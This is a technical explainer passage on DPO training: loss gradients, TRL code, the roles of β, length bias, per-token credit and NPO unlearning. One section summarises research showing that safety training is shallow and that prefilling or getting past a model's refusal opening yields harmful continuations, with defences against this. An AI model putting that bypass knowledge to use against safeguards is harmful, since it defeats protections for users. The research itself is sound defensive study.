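The bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one. It does not depend on the reference model, which enters the gradient only through the middle factor, a single number between 0 and 1 for each pair. This weight is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a labeller would choose the dispreferred answer. It is near 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the dispreferred answer and near 0 when they strongly favour the preferred one.

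At β = 0.5, the numbers for the Canberra pair are:

| State of the trained model | Relative margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the wrong way | −2 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| Start of training | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Canberra 0.3, Sydney 0.5, Melbourne 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.525 | 0.41 |
| The optimum for a reward gap of 1 | 2 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Far past the optimum | 10 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The second row holds for every pair in every dataset, because the two copies start out identical. A reference that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.999 would produce the same numbers as one that gave it 0.001. The weight depends on how far training has changed the relative probabilities of the two answers, so at first DPO gives equal weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly.

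In the third row, the probability of Canberra has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 and that of Sydney has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5. Their log-ratios are 0.405 and −0.336, which differ by 0.742. Multiplying by β gives 0.371, and −log σ(0.371) is 0.525. Melbourne has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, but the loss would be the same if the extra 0.1 had gone to other answers outside the pair.

The weight also makes training settle. Suppose 73% of labellers choose Canberra and 27% choose Sydney. At a relative margin of 2, each pair that favours Canberra has a weight of 0.27 and each pair that favours Sydney has a weight of 0.73. The total pull toward Canberra is 0.73 × 0.27 and the total pull toward Sydney is 0.27 × 0.73, so the two cancel. With equal weights, the pull toward Canberra would be stronger at every margin, and the model would keep moving in that direction.

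Rafailov and colleagues saw something like this when they tried unlikelihood training, a loss without the weight. It raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x), with an optional coefficient on the second part. On the Reddit summarisation task, both printed samples begin with a few words related to the post and then repeat the word "when" dozens of times. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of log-probabilities, and they left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless. Two samples from one baseline are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the explanation fits the gradient. The unweighted loss keeps pushing as hard as it did at the start even after a dispreferred answer has become very unlikely, when DPO has almost stopped pushing on that pair.

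### One training step in code

*Training customization*, Hugging Face's guide to its open-source training library TRL, shows the code for a training step. The last line computes a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), to demonstrate how to swap in a different objective. The code for DPO differs only in that line, which computes −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)).

The program joins the prompt to each of its two answers and converts the results to tokens. It stacks the sequences into a batch, with the preferred answers in the first half and the dispreferred ones in the second. The model being trained processes the batch at once and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Since the output at one position predicts the token at the next, the code shifts the sequence by one place before looking up the log-probability of each token that actually occurs.

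To exclude the prompt, the program then multiplies each token's log-probability by a mask that is zero for prompt tokens and one for answer tokens. It sums the products to get log π_θ(y|x), one number for each answer.

Forgetting to mask the prompt would not change the margin. In an ordinary language model, the probability of a prompt token depends only on the tokens before it, so the prompt adds the same amount to both answers' totals, and this amount cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. But including the prompt would distort the implicit rewards that the program logs, and it would affect any loss that treats answers singly or divides by their length.

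Next, the reference model processes the same batch. The code runs it in a mode that doesn't keep the intermediate results needed for gradients, which saves memory and ensures that nothing can update its weights. The program now has four log-probabilities for each pair. For the third row of the table they are:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −1.204 | −0.693 | −0.511 |
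| Reference model | −1.609 | −0.357 | −1.253 |

The difference between the margins is 0.742. The program multiplies it by β, applies −log σ and averages over the batch. It then works backwards through the trained model to find how each of the model's weights affected the loss. For this pair, the signal that enters the model is β times the pair's weight, 0.5 × 0.41 ≈ 0.20, with a plus sign on the log-probability of "Canberra" and a minus sign on that of "Sydney". An optimiser turns the gradients into a small change to every trainable weight.

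Both margins in the table are negative, so "Sydney" is still the more likely answer. But TRL would count this pair as correct in the accuracy it logs during training, because the implicit reward is higher for "Canberra" (0.20) than for "Sydney" (−0.17). A high accuracy means that most pairs have moved in the right direction since training started.

Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64, a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and β = 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation). As of 2026, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the reference page in its TRL library, lists the same learning rate and β = 0.1 as defaults. The library also cuts off each sequence (prompt and answer together) after 1,024 tokens by default, so training on long answers with these settings compares only their beginnings.

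### Storing the reference values, or doing without a second model

Using a second full copy of the model requires more memory and time. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass through the reference model increases the computation in each step by about a third.

When the dataset is fixed, the program can compute the reference log-probabilities once before training, because neither the reference model nor the answers change. It can then delete the reference model and keep two numbers per pair instead of billions of weights. TRL has a setting for this, which Hugging Face describes as a way to save memory. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that it cuts peak memory by about 50%. That seems optimistic for full fine-tuning with the AdamW optimiser, because training stores a gradient and two running averages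 for every weight of the trained model in addition to the weight itself, while the reference model needs only its weights. The saving is proportionally larger when few weights are being trained.

Precomputing can't be combined with TRL's option to refresh the reference during training, because the stored values would go out of date. TRL also doesn't support precomputing for streamed datasets. If the model samples new answers as it trains, they can't be scored in advance, so the reference has to score them during training.

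Hugging Face also documents loading the reference model with its weights rounded to 8 bits. This saves memory, but the two models no longer give exactly the same probabilities, so the log-ratios are only close to zero when training starts. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, would cause a similar mismatch, and TRL turns it off in both models by default.

When only an adapter is being trained, one copy of the large weights can serve as both the trained model and the reference. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a correction, computed from a pair of small matrices, to each large matrix it is attached to. Because the original weights don't change, the program can get the reference log-probabilities by switching the adapter off and running the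 same model again.

This works only if the original weights are the intended reference. If SFT also used an adapter and DPO continues training it, switching it off gives the model from before SFT. The log-ratios then include everything the model learned in SFT, so they aren't zero at the start. Hugging Face describes two solutions. One is to load the model twice, each time with the SFT adapter, which is very inefficient. The other is to merge the SFT adapter into the base weights and train a new adapter for DPO, so that switching off the new one recovers the SFT model. The mistake is easy to miss in hand-written code because the program still runs and the loss still falls, but a first loss other than 0.693 reveals it.

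### The two roles of β

In the RLHF objective, β weights the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The DPO loss has no divergence term, so β acts differently there and has two effects.

First, it sets the relative margin at which a pair settles. If a fraction p of labellers choose the preferred answer, the average loss is lowest at

Δ_θ − Δ_ref = (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

With 73% agreement, this target is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1. With unanimous labels there is no finite target, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. This is common in practice because most datasets contain each pair only once, with one label. The margin then stops growing because of disagreement across similar pairs or because training ends.

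Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, describes the β in the loss as the weight of the KL penalty divided by the noise in the labels. Noisier labels mean that labellers agree less often for a given difference in reward. DPO can't separate the penalty from the noise, so halving the penalty's weight has the same effect on the loss as doubling the noise.

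Second, β multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the relative margin is −β/2, so a tenfold smaller β makes the first step tenfold smaller if nothing else changes. This works against the first role, since a small β sets a distant target but makes the model move toward it slowly.

Kruzhilov demonstrated the conflict by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. The optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradient. Across a 20-fold range of β, the size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. The divergence from the reference was largest at an intermediate value, β = 0.002, where it reached 0.83 nats per token. It was 0.54 at β = 0.01. The model barely moved at the smallest value, 0.0005, where, under the usual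 reading of β, it should have drifted furthest.

The explanation assumes that training on a pair effectively ends once the gradient has fallen below some tolerance τ, which stands for noise, a shrinking learning rate and limited time. Setting β · σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) equal to τ gives the relative margin at which this happens:

Δ_θ − Δ_ref = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is under the tolerance from the first step and the model doesn't change. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ. Beyond that, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, as in the standard account. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006 in these runs, which puts the peak near β = 0.003. Because the estimate comes from the same runs, they support the shape of the curve more than its position. A different learning rate or a longer run would shift the peak.

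This is less of a problem for most users, because the common setting of 0.1 is far above the peak in these runs. Most people also train with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and so removes much of any constant factor. Kruzhilov still found suppressed training under AdamW at very small β. The experiments cover LoRA training on models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the numbers apply to full fine-tuning. They are evidence against Lambert's claim that the dataset and β determine DPO's final distance from the reference. That claim describes the minimum of the loss, but training runs often stop somewhere else.

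A more common mistake is comparing loss values between runs. The loss depends only on β times the relative margin, so a loss of 0.525 corresponds to a relative margin of 0.74 at β = 0.5 and 3.7 at β = 0.1. Kruzhilov trained two models on the UltraFeedback dataset, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points.

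The proposed remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant so that it starts at zero:

L_norm = (1/β) · log( (1 + exp(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref))) / 2 )

Dividing the loss by the positive constant β doesn't move its minimum, so β keeps its first role. The gradient loses the factor β, and the learning rate alone sets the scale of the update. With SGD, training on the new loss at β times the old learning rate should produce the same run, and on UltraFeedback the validation curves nearly coincided. On HelpSteer3, eight pairs of runs matched in this way showed no significant difference in benchmark scores. The change therefore makes β easier to tune but doesn't improve the best achievable model, and Kruzhilov claims no more than that.

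As β approaches zero, L_norm approaches −(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)/2, a straight line whose gradient never shrinks. Apart from a constant factor, this is the unweighted loss, which is unlikelihood training with equal coefficients. When Kruzhilov trained a model this way, the run was less stable than any with a positive β, yet it was among the best at separating held-out pairs. So removing the weight doesn't always produce gibberish within a limited run, but because the gradient no longer shrinks, the outcome depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

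### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, but could measure the true reward only in the simplest one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on film reviews and had it continue the first few words of a review, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and compared them in all six possible pairs, preferring whichever the classifier scored as more positive.

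Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest average reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference. It even beat PPO runs trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods aim at the same optimum, so the result suggests that PPO was failing to reach it. The experiment is a good test of optimisation, but it favoured DPO because the labels contained no human error and the pairs came from the reference model. DPO did well even though the labels didn't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes noisy choices. The classifier always chose the more positive text, however small the difference.

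The summarisation test on Reddit posts used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. At temperature zero, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so about 57% of the time. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and zero was PPO's best setting. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's held up better. The researchers also tested both models on news articles without training them further. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%, which is some evidence that DPO's advantage wasn't confined to Reddit.

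The wording of the GPT-4 judge's prompt mattered more than those headline figures show, because it changed whether DPO or PPO came out ahead in a direct comparison. When the prompt asked which summary covered the important points better, DPO won 47% of the time. When it also asked for concision, DPO won 54%. Human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time, so the researchers used the second prompt for their main results. That was reasonable, because with the first prompt GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

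In the same human study, the plain SFT model won 43% of its comparisons with PPO, so human raters barely distinguished PPO from the model it had started from, though the sample was only 122 responses. GPT-4 preferred PPO more often, in 68% of comparisons under the concise prompt. If PPO gained little from its training, beating it was less of an achievement.

For dialogue, the researchers compared the DPO model's answers with the preferred answers in the Anthropic test set, again with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those answers, and it did about as well as best-of-128 sampling, the stand-in for PPO. One of the printed examples shows that a win in this comparison didn't always mean a better answer. Asked for help with an essay on the American civil rights movement, the DPO model wrote that African Americans were the country's dominant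 racial group at the time, and it was still repeating its offer to write the essay when it hit the length limit. GPT-4 judged this more detailed and more helpful than the dataset's preferred answer, which sensibly asked what the essay was about.

Late in training, DPO's performance on dialogue also dropped slightly, and Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether this was over-optimisation like that seen in RLHF. They had hardly tuned β, so the results may understate how well DPO can perform.

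Wider adoption of DPO took a few months. According to Lambert, people needed until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made it work well, and then the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted a wave of research. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that laboratories with enough engineers can get higher peak performance by other means. DPO still appears in recent training recipes, often in modified form. For Nemotron 3, Nvidia combined it with a second loss that classifies answers as good or bad, and for LFM2, Liquid AI used a version that normalises for length.

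## How the ratio is spread over an answer's tokens

Because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, its log-ratio is a sum too. If y_t is the t-th token and c_t is everything before it (the prompt and the answer so far), then

log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π_θ(y_t|c_t) / π_ref(y_t|c_t) )

The DPO loss depends only on the log-probability ratios summed over each answer's tokens. A small shift on every token can produce the same total as a large shift on one.

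Suppose "Canberra" consists of two tokens, "Can" and "berra", and training has raised the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, a log-ratio of 0.405. Since only three answers are possible, both models give "berra" probability 1 after "Can", so its log-ratio is zero and "Can" accounts for the whole 0.405. Longer answers have many more points where the text could have continued differently, and the total log-ratio can be spread over all of them.

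### One label for the whole answer

A labeller chooses between whole answers and doesn't mark the words that made one better. The gradient applies a pair's weight equally to all the tokens in both answers. A training step therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred answer, including any mistakes, and pushes down the probability of every token in the dispreferred one, including any correct facts.

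In practice, training affects some tokens more than others, partly because shared openings cancel. If the two answers are "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", the first three words have the same context in both, so they add the same amount to both log-ratios and drop out of the margin. Words after the first difference don't cancel, even when they match. "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" end with the same three words, but training raises their probability after "Canberra" and lowers it after "Sydney".

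The size of each token's update also depends on how predictable the token was. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A small increase in a token's score raises its log-probability by 1 − p times that increase, where p is the token's current probability. The factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.8 for a token with probability 0.2. Most of the update therefore goes to less predictable tokens, which aren't always the ones that made the answer good or bad.

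Training has to compare many pairs to assign credit to tokens more accurately. If a phrase is equally common in preferred and dispreferred answers, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel over the dataset. A typical mistake appears more often in dispreferred answers, so training lowers its probability more often than it raises it.

### A token's log-ratio as an advantage

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, gave the log-ratio of a single token a meaning of its own. They treat writing an answer as a series of decisions, each of which adds one token to the text so far. Every partial answer has a value V, the highest expected reward still obtainable from that point, after the KL penalty. For the optimal model,

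β · (log-ratio of the token) = r_t + V(after the token) − V(before it)

where r_t is any reward paid for that token. Reinforcement learning calls the right-hand side the advantage: how much better or worse the prospects are because of this choice. When we add up the advantages over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the total reward minus the value of the bare prompt, which is β log Z(x), and this is the implicit reward again.

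At β = 0.5, the value of the Canberra prompt is 0.41. Once the optimal model has written "Can", a reward of 1 is certain, so the value rises to 1 and the token's advantage is 0.59. The reward of 1 arrives with the next token, "berra", and no further reward follows, so that token's advantage is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the model starts with "Syd" instead, the value drops from 0.41 to 0, an advantage of −0.41. These advantages match the implicit rewards of the two answers, 0.59 and −0.41.

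So labels on whole answers can, in theory, lead to correct credit for single tokens. But the theorem allows more than one description of that credit. A reward given at "Can" and a reward given at "berra" produce the same preferences and the same optimal model, so nobody can tell from the data which token the reward came from.

A more practical problem is that the result describes the optimum. The log-ratios of every possible answer to a prompt would determine the split between tokens, because the probabilities of complete answers determine the probability of each next token. But a typical dataset has only two answers per prompt. Two models could have the same loss on a pair even if one lowers the bad answer's total by making its false date less likely and the other by making its first word less likely.

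There is little evidence that training produces the sensible split. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and coloured each token of a summary by its implicit reward. In the main example, someone had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. Both errors stood out in the token rewards, which hardly changed elsewhere. This is encouraging, particularly because the second error stood out even after the first. But the evidence is only a handful of examples with planted errors, and Rafailov and colleagues ask for a larger study.

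They also tested a consequence of the theory. If the log-ratios contain the advantages, searching for a high-probability answer under the optimal model is equivalent to searching for a high penalised reward. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step instead of one, raised the model's win rate by 10% to 15% with five beams. With more beams, the answers became extremely long and the win rate fell. Beam search can also help language models that have had no preference training, so the gain is only weak support for the theory.

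### Length bias

An answer's log-ratio starts at zero whatever its length, but it depends on length as soon as the weights change. If training makes every token slightly less likely, with an average log-ratio of −0.05 per token, the sum is −1 over 20 tokens and −10 over 200.

If the short answer is preferred, the relative margin is now +9. At β = 0.1, the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.34, although the model has learned nothing about the quality of either answer. If the long answer is preferred, the margin is −9 and the loss has risen to 1.24. An upward drift has the opposite effect, so when labellers tend to prefer longer answers, the model can reduce its average loss by making the tokens of all answers slightly more likely.

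Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much DPO lengthens answers. In the training data, preferred answers were only slightly longer than dispreferred ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the Anthropic dialogues and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. But Pythia models trained on the data with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the datasets. Smaller values of β led to longer answers.

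The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers sampled from the trained models. Park and colleagues conclude that DPO exploits errors outside its training data, much as reinforcement learning exploits a reward model. That may be right, but some of the correlation follows from summing log-ratios over tokens. The log-ratio averaged over a model's own samples is the KL divergence from the reference model, and each extra token adds zero or more to it on average. Longer samples would therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if no labeller cared about length.

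Their remedy subtracts α points of reward per token in the RLHF objective. The usual derivation then gives the loss

L = −log σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

where |y| is the number of tokens. The new term reduces the weight of pairs in which the longer answer won and increases the weight of pairs in which the shorter one won. With α = 0.01, for example, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and one that is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73.

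With the penalty, average lengths stayed much closer to those of the SFT model. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Comparing models at the same average answer length is more informative. A larger β can also make standard DPO's answers shorter, but at equal length the penalised models beat it by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. So the penalty removed much of the padding while keeping the other improvements from training.

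The penalty also changed the course of training. In a standard run on dialogue, answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass over the data). The win rate peaked at that point, while length and divergence kept growing. The penalised run improved steadily for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate at less than 40% of the divergence. This result is more impressive because GPT-4's bias towards long answers put the penalised model at a disadvantage. However, the experiments cover only one model size and two datasets.

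### Dividing by length

Another option is to replace each sum with an average:

L = −log σ( β( log-ratio(y_w)/|y_w| − log-ratio(y_l)/|y_l| ) )

Dividing each answer's total log-ratio by its length turns both −1 over 20 tokens and −10 over 200 tokens into −0.05, so a uniform per-token drift no longer affects the margin. SimPO, which has no reference model, also divides log-probabilities by length.

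Averaging the log-ratio over tokens means the loss no longer corresponds to the original KL-penalised objective. Suppose two answers, of 20 and 200 tokens, both have an average log-ratio of +0.05. Both count equally in the loss, but the first has become 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model and the second about 22,000 times. In effect, β is divided by the answer's length, so the frozen model constrains the total probability of long answers less.

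Dividing by length also reduces the effect of a single mistake. If one false statement has a log-ratio of −4 and all the other tokens are at zero, the average is −0.2 in a 20-token answer and −0.02 in a 200-token answer. Each token's gradient shrinks by the same factor of ten. This is reasonable if quality is spread evenly through an answer, but less so if a single step decides whether a proof is correct. If the labels favour long answers for their length, dividing doesn't correct that preference, whereas Park and colleagues' penalty acts on it directly.

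Values of β don't carry over between standard DPO and the version that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens. At β = 0.1, a relative margin of 10 between two 200-token answers gives the logistic function an input of 1 in standard DPO and 0.005 in the length-normalized version.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

A 200-token answer can reach a log-ratio of −10 through its first token alone, if that token's probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.00002 and the probabilities of the later tokens don't change. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the safety training of two widely used chat models had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens.

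One study compared the chat models Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with their untuned base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer. The KL divergence between the chat model's next-token probabilities and the base model's was far higher at the first few tokens of the answers than later on. The chat models nearly always refused in the same few words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

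Those words prevent most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A refusal usually continues as a refusal, and a model learns this from ordinary text.

Qi and colleagues argue that standard training does little to change the probabilities of tokens later in an answer. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it gets little feedback on what should follow one. This is a weakness because, if anything gets the model past its usual opening, the rest of the answer comes from probabilities close to the base model's.

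One remedy was to train on artificial examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. This made Llama considerably more robust, and its win rate on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

They also designed a loss for companies that let customers fine-tune a safe model. The frozen reference is the safe model, the data are single answers rather than pairs, and each token has its own β:

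L = −Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log-ratio_t )

The gradient for each token is the ordinary SFT gradient times 2σ(−β_t · log-ratio_t). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the safe model. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token's log-ratio reaches 2, the factor is 0.04 at β_t = 2 but still 0.90 at β_t = 0.1. Training therefore soon stops changing the opening of an answer, while later tokens train almost as they would under ordinary SFT.

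Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before any of this fine-tuning. The results afterwards were:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | Harmful answers, new loss | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | | |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
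| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The loss protected the model well and reduced performance only slightly on most tasks. Mathematics scores dropped more, though not with Gemma (63.3 with ordinary SFT, 63.6 with the new loss). Because this method restrains only a few tokens, it restricts learning less than the uniform KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested. Like that penalty, it works only while the provider controls the training.

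Both chat models came out of their companies' full training pipelines, so the result isn't specifically about DPO. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured DPO directly in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose safety training had been removed, on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, then computed the log-ratio at each token of 200 unsafe test answers. Between positions 20 and 100, well past the opening, standard DPO had an average log-ratio of −3.3 per token, which makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than under the reference model.

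This fits the gradient, since DPO pushes down every token of a dispreferred answer, while SFT on refusals doesn't train on the harmful text. It doesn't refute Qi and colleagues, who used different models and compared whole next-token distributions. The log-ratio can also be low for one wording of an answer but not for a paraphrase. In a variant that presented easier pairs first and replaced the reference model between stages, the average was −9.0. In 15% to 29% of cases, those models still continued a harmful answer once it had begun, down from 34% to 60% with standard DPO.

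*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that shallow refusals don't come from a failure to represent harm. The researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at various depths of an answer and read the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answer went on. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens, which may partly explain why it does so little to stop a harmful answer.

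### What changes inside the model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO changes a model's weights in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Part of each layer in such a model works like a large set of switches. Each switch responds to a certain pattern in the model's internal state and, when active, adds a fixed vector to that state, which makes some words more likely. Lee and colleagues identified vectors that promote insults and obscenities. DPO barely changed these vectors or any other weight in the model, but the switches for the insult and obscenity vectors became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the internal state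 away from the patterns that trigger them.

The model had therefore kept its ability to produce toxic text and learned to bypass it. As a check, the researchers made the toxic vectors easier to trigger, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458 without retraining. Lee and colleagues hypothesize that the KL penalty keeps the changes small and spread out, but the DPO loss contains no such penalty on the weights. A low learning rate and a short run could also explain this pattern.

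*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee co-wrote, corrects part of this account. It covers GPT-2 medium and three larger models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers set only the toxic switches in each original model to their average activity after DPO. This produced about 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B and around 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network, a little over half of them towards less toxic text and the others towards more.

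Yang and colleagues copied over all the shifts in the less toxic direction and left out those in the opposite direction. This matched or exceeded DPO's effect in two models and came close in the other two, which shows that the helpful shifts are sufficient but doesn't reproduce everything DPO did. Lee and colleagues' more basic finding, that the weights barely changed and the toxic vectors were still there, held up in all four models.

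Both studies concern toxicity, and results for preferences in general are less uniform. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six training methods on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They tested how well a linear classifier could distinguish preferred from dispreferred answers using the model's internal state. DPO made this harder in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, although both models scored slightly higher on a conversation benchmark afterwards (6.45 against 6.33, and 7.39 against 7.35). KTO and GRPO made it easier. Such a classifier shows only what can be read from the internal state, not what the model uses to choose its words. Still, the differences are a reason to test the toxicity results before extending them to other methods or behaviours.

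## Training on undesired answers alone

A common reason for unlearning is a request to delete personal data. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, and a language model may have memorised that data in training. Retraining the model without the data would remove its influence but usually costs too much. Unlearning methods instead fine-tune the existing model, ideally until it behaves like one that was never trained on the data. Researchers call the examples to remove the forget set and the remaining training examples the retain set.

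### Gradient ascent and its collapse

The simplest method runs SFT in reverse. SFT minimises −log π_θ(y|x). Gradient ascent, so called because it climbs the SFT loss, minimises

L_GA = log π_θ(y|x)

averaged over the forget set.

The SFT loss can't fall below zero, but the reversed loss has no lower bound, because a log-probability has none.

Gradient ascent also pushes harder as the answer's probability p falls, so the push is strongest when there is almost nothing left to remove. It pushes the answer's raw score down with a strength of 1 − p, the factor that links raw scores to log-probabilities. If the answer to forget is "Sydney", with a reference probability of 0.7, the strength starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.993 by the time the probability has dropped to 0.007.

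This matters because the weights that produce one answer also produce the rest of the model's text. In the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw, the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply as general performance fell to zero. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse too, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble one that never saw the data. With only 1% of the data to forget, the best result came at the sixth gradient step. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from case to case, and they found no pattern.

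### Half of the DPO loss

In terms of log-ratios, the DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(β · log-ratio(y_w) − β · log-ratio(y_l)). To get Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), we delete the preferred answer's term and multiply by 2/β:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log-ratio(y)) = (2/β) · log( 1 + (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β )

This loss falls towards zero as the answer's probability shrinks, but never below it. Its gradient is

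∇L_NPO = W · ∇log π_θ(y|x), where W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

Gradient ascent has the same gradient with W fixed at 1. NPO also starts at W = 1, but then W shrinks as the answer becomes less likely:

| Fall in the answer's probability | W at β = 0.1 | W at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (start of training) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times less likely | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 100 times less likely | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 times less likely | 0.40 | 0.000002 |

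At β = 0.1, the updates against a short answer weaken only gradually. A long answer reaches the lower rows of the table sooner, because if each of its 200 tokens becomes 7% less likely, the whole answer becomes about two million times less likely.

When the preferred answer is removed from the DPO loss, β log Z(x) no longer cancels, so the proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum doesn't carry over. NPO amounts to DPO with an imaginary preferred answer whose log-ratio stays at zero. For any value of β, the NPO loss is lowest when the unwanted answer has probability zero, so β affects only how training approaches that minimum.

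As β approaches zero, π_θ^β and π_ref^β both approach 1, so W stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the loss as well, showing that it approaches the plain log-ratio after the constant (2/β) log 2 is subtracted.

They also prove that the model's distance from its starting point grows logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, compared with linearly under gradient ascent. The theorem covers logistic regression with two classes. It assumes that there are no more examples to forget than input dimensions and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so unlearning one example hardly disturbs the predictions on another. Answers in ordinary language share most of their words, so unlearning one disturbs others, and this interference is what makes a collapse so damaging. The theorem is therefore better support for the intuition about W than a guide to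 what happens in a language model. Logarithmic growth also continues without limit. In this setting, training ten times as long lowers the log-probability of an unwanted label by roughly another 2.3/β nats.

### Forgetting invented authors

The main test of NPO was TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, written by GPT-4. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the whole set and then tried to remove what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10%). For comparison, they trained another copy without the data on those authors.

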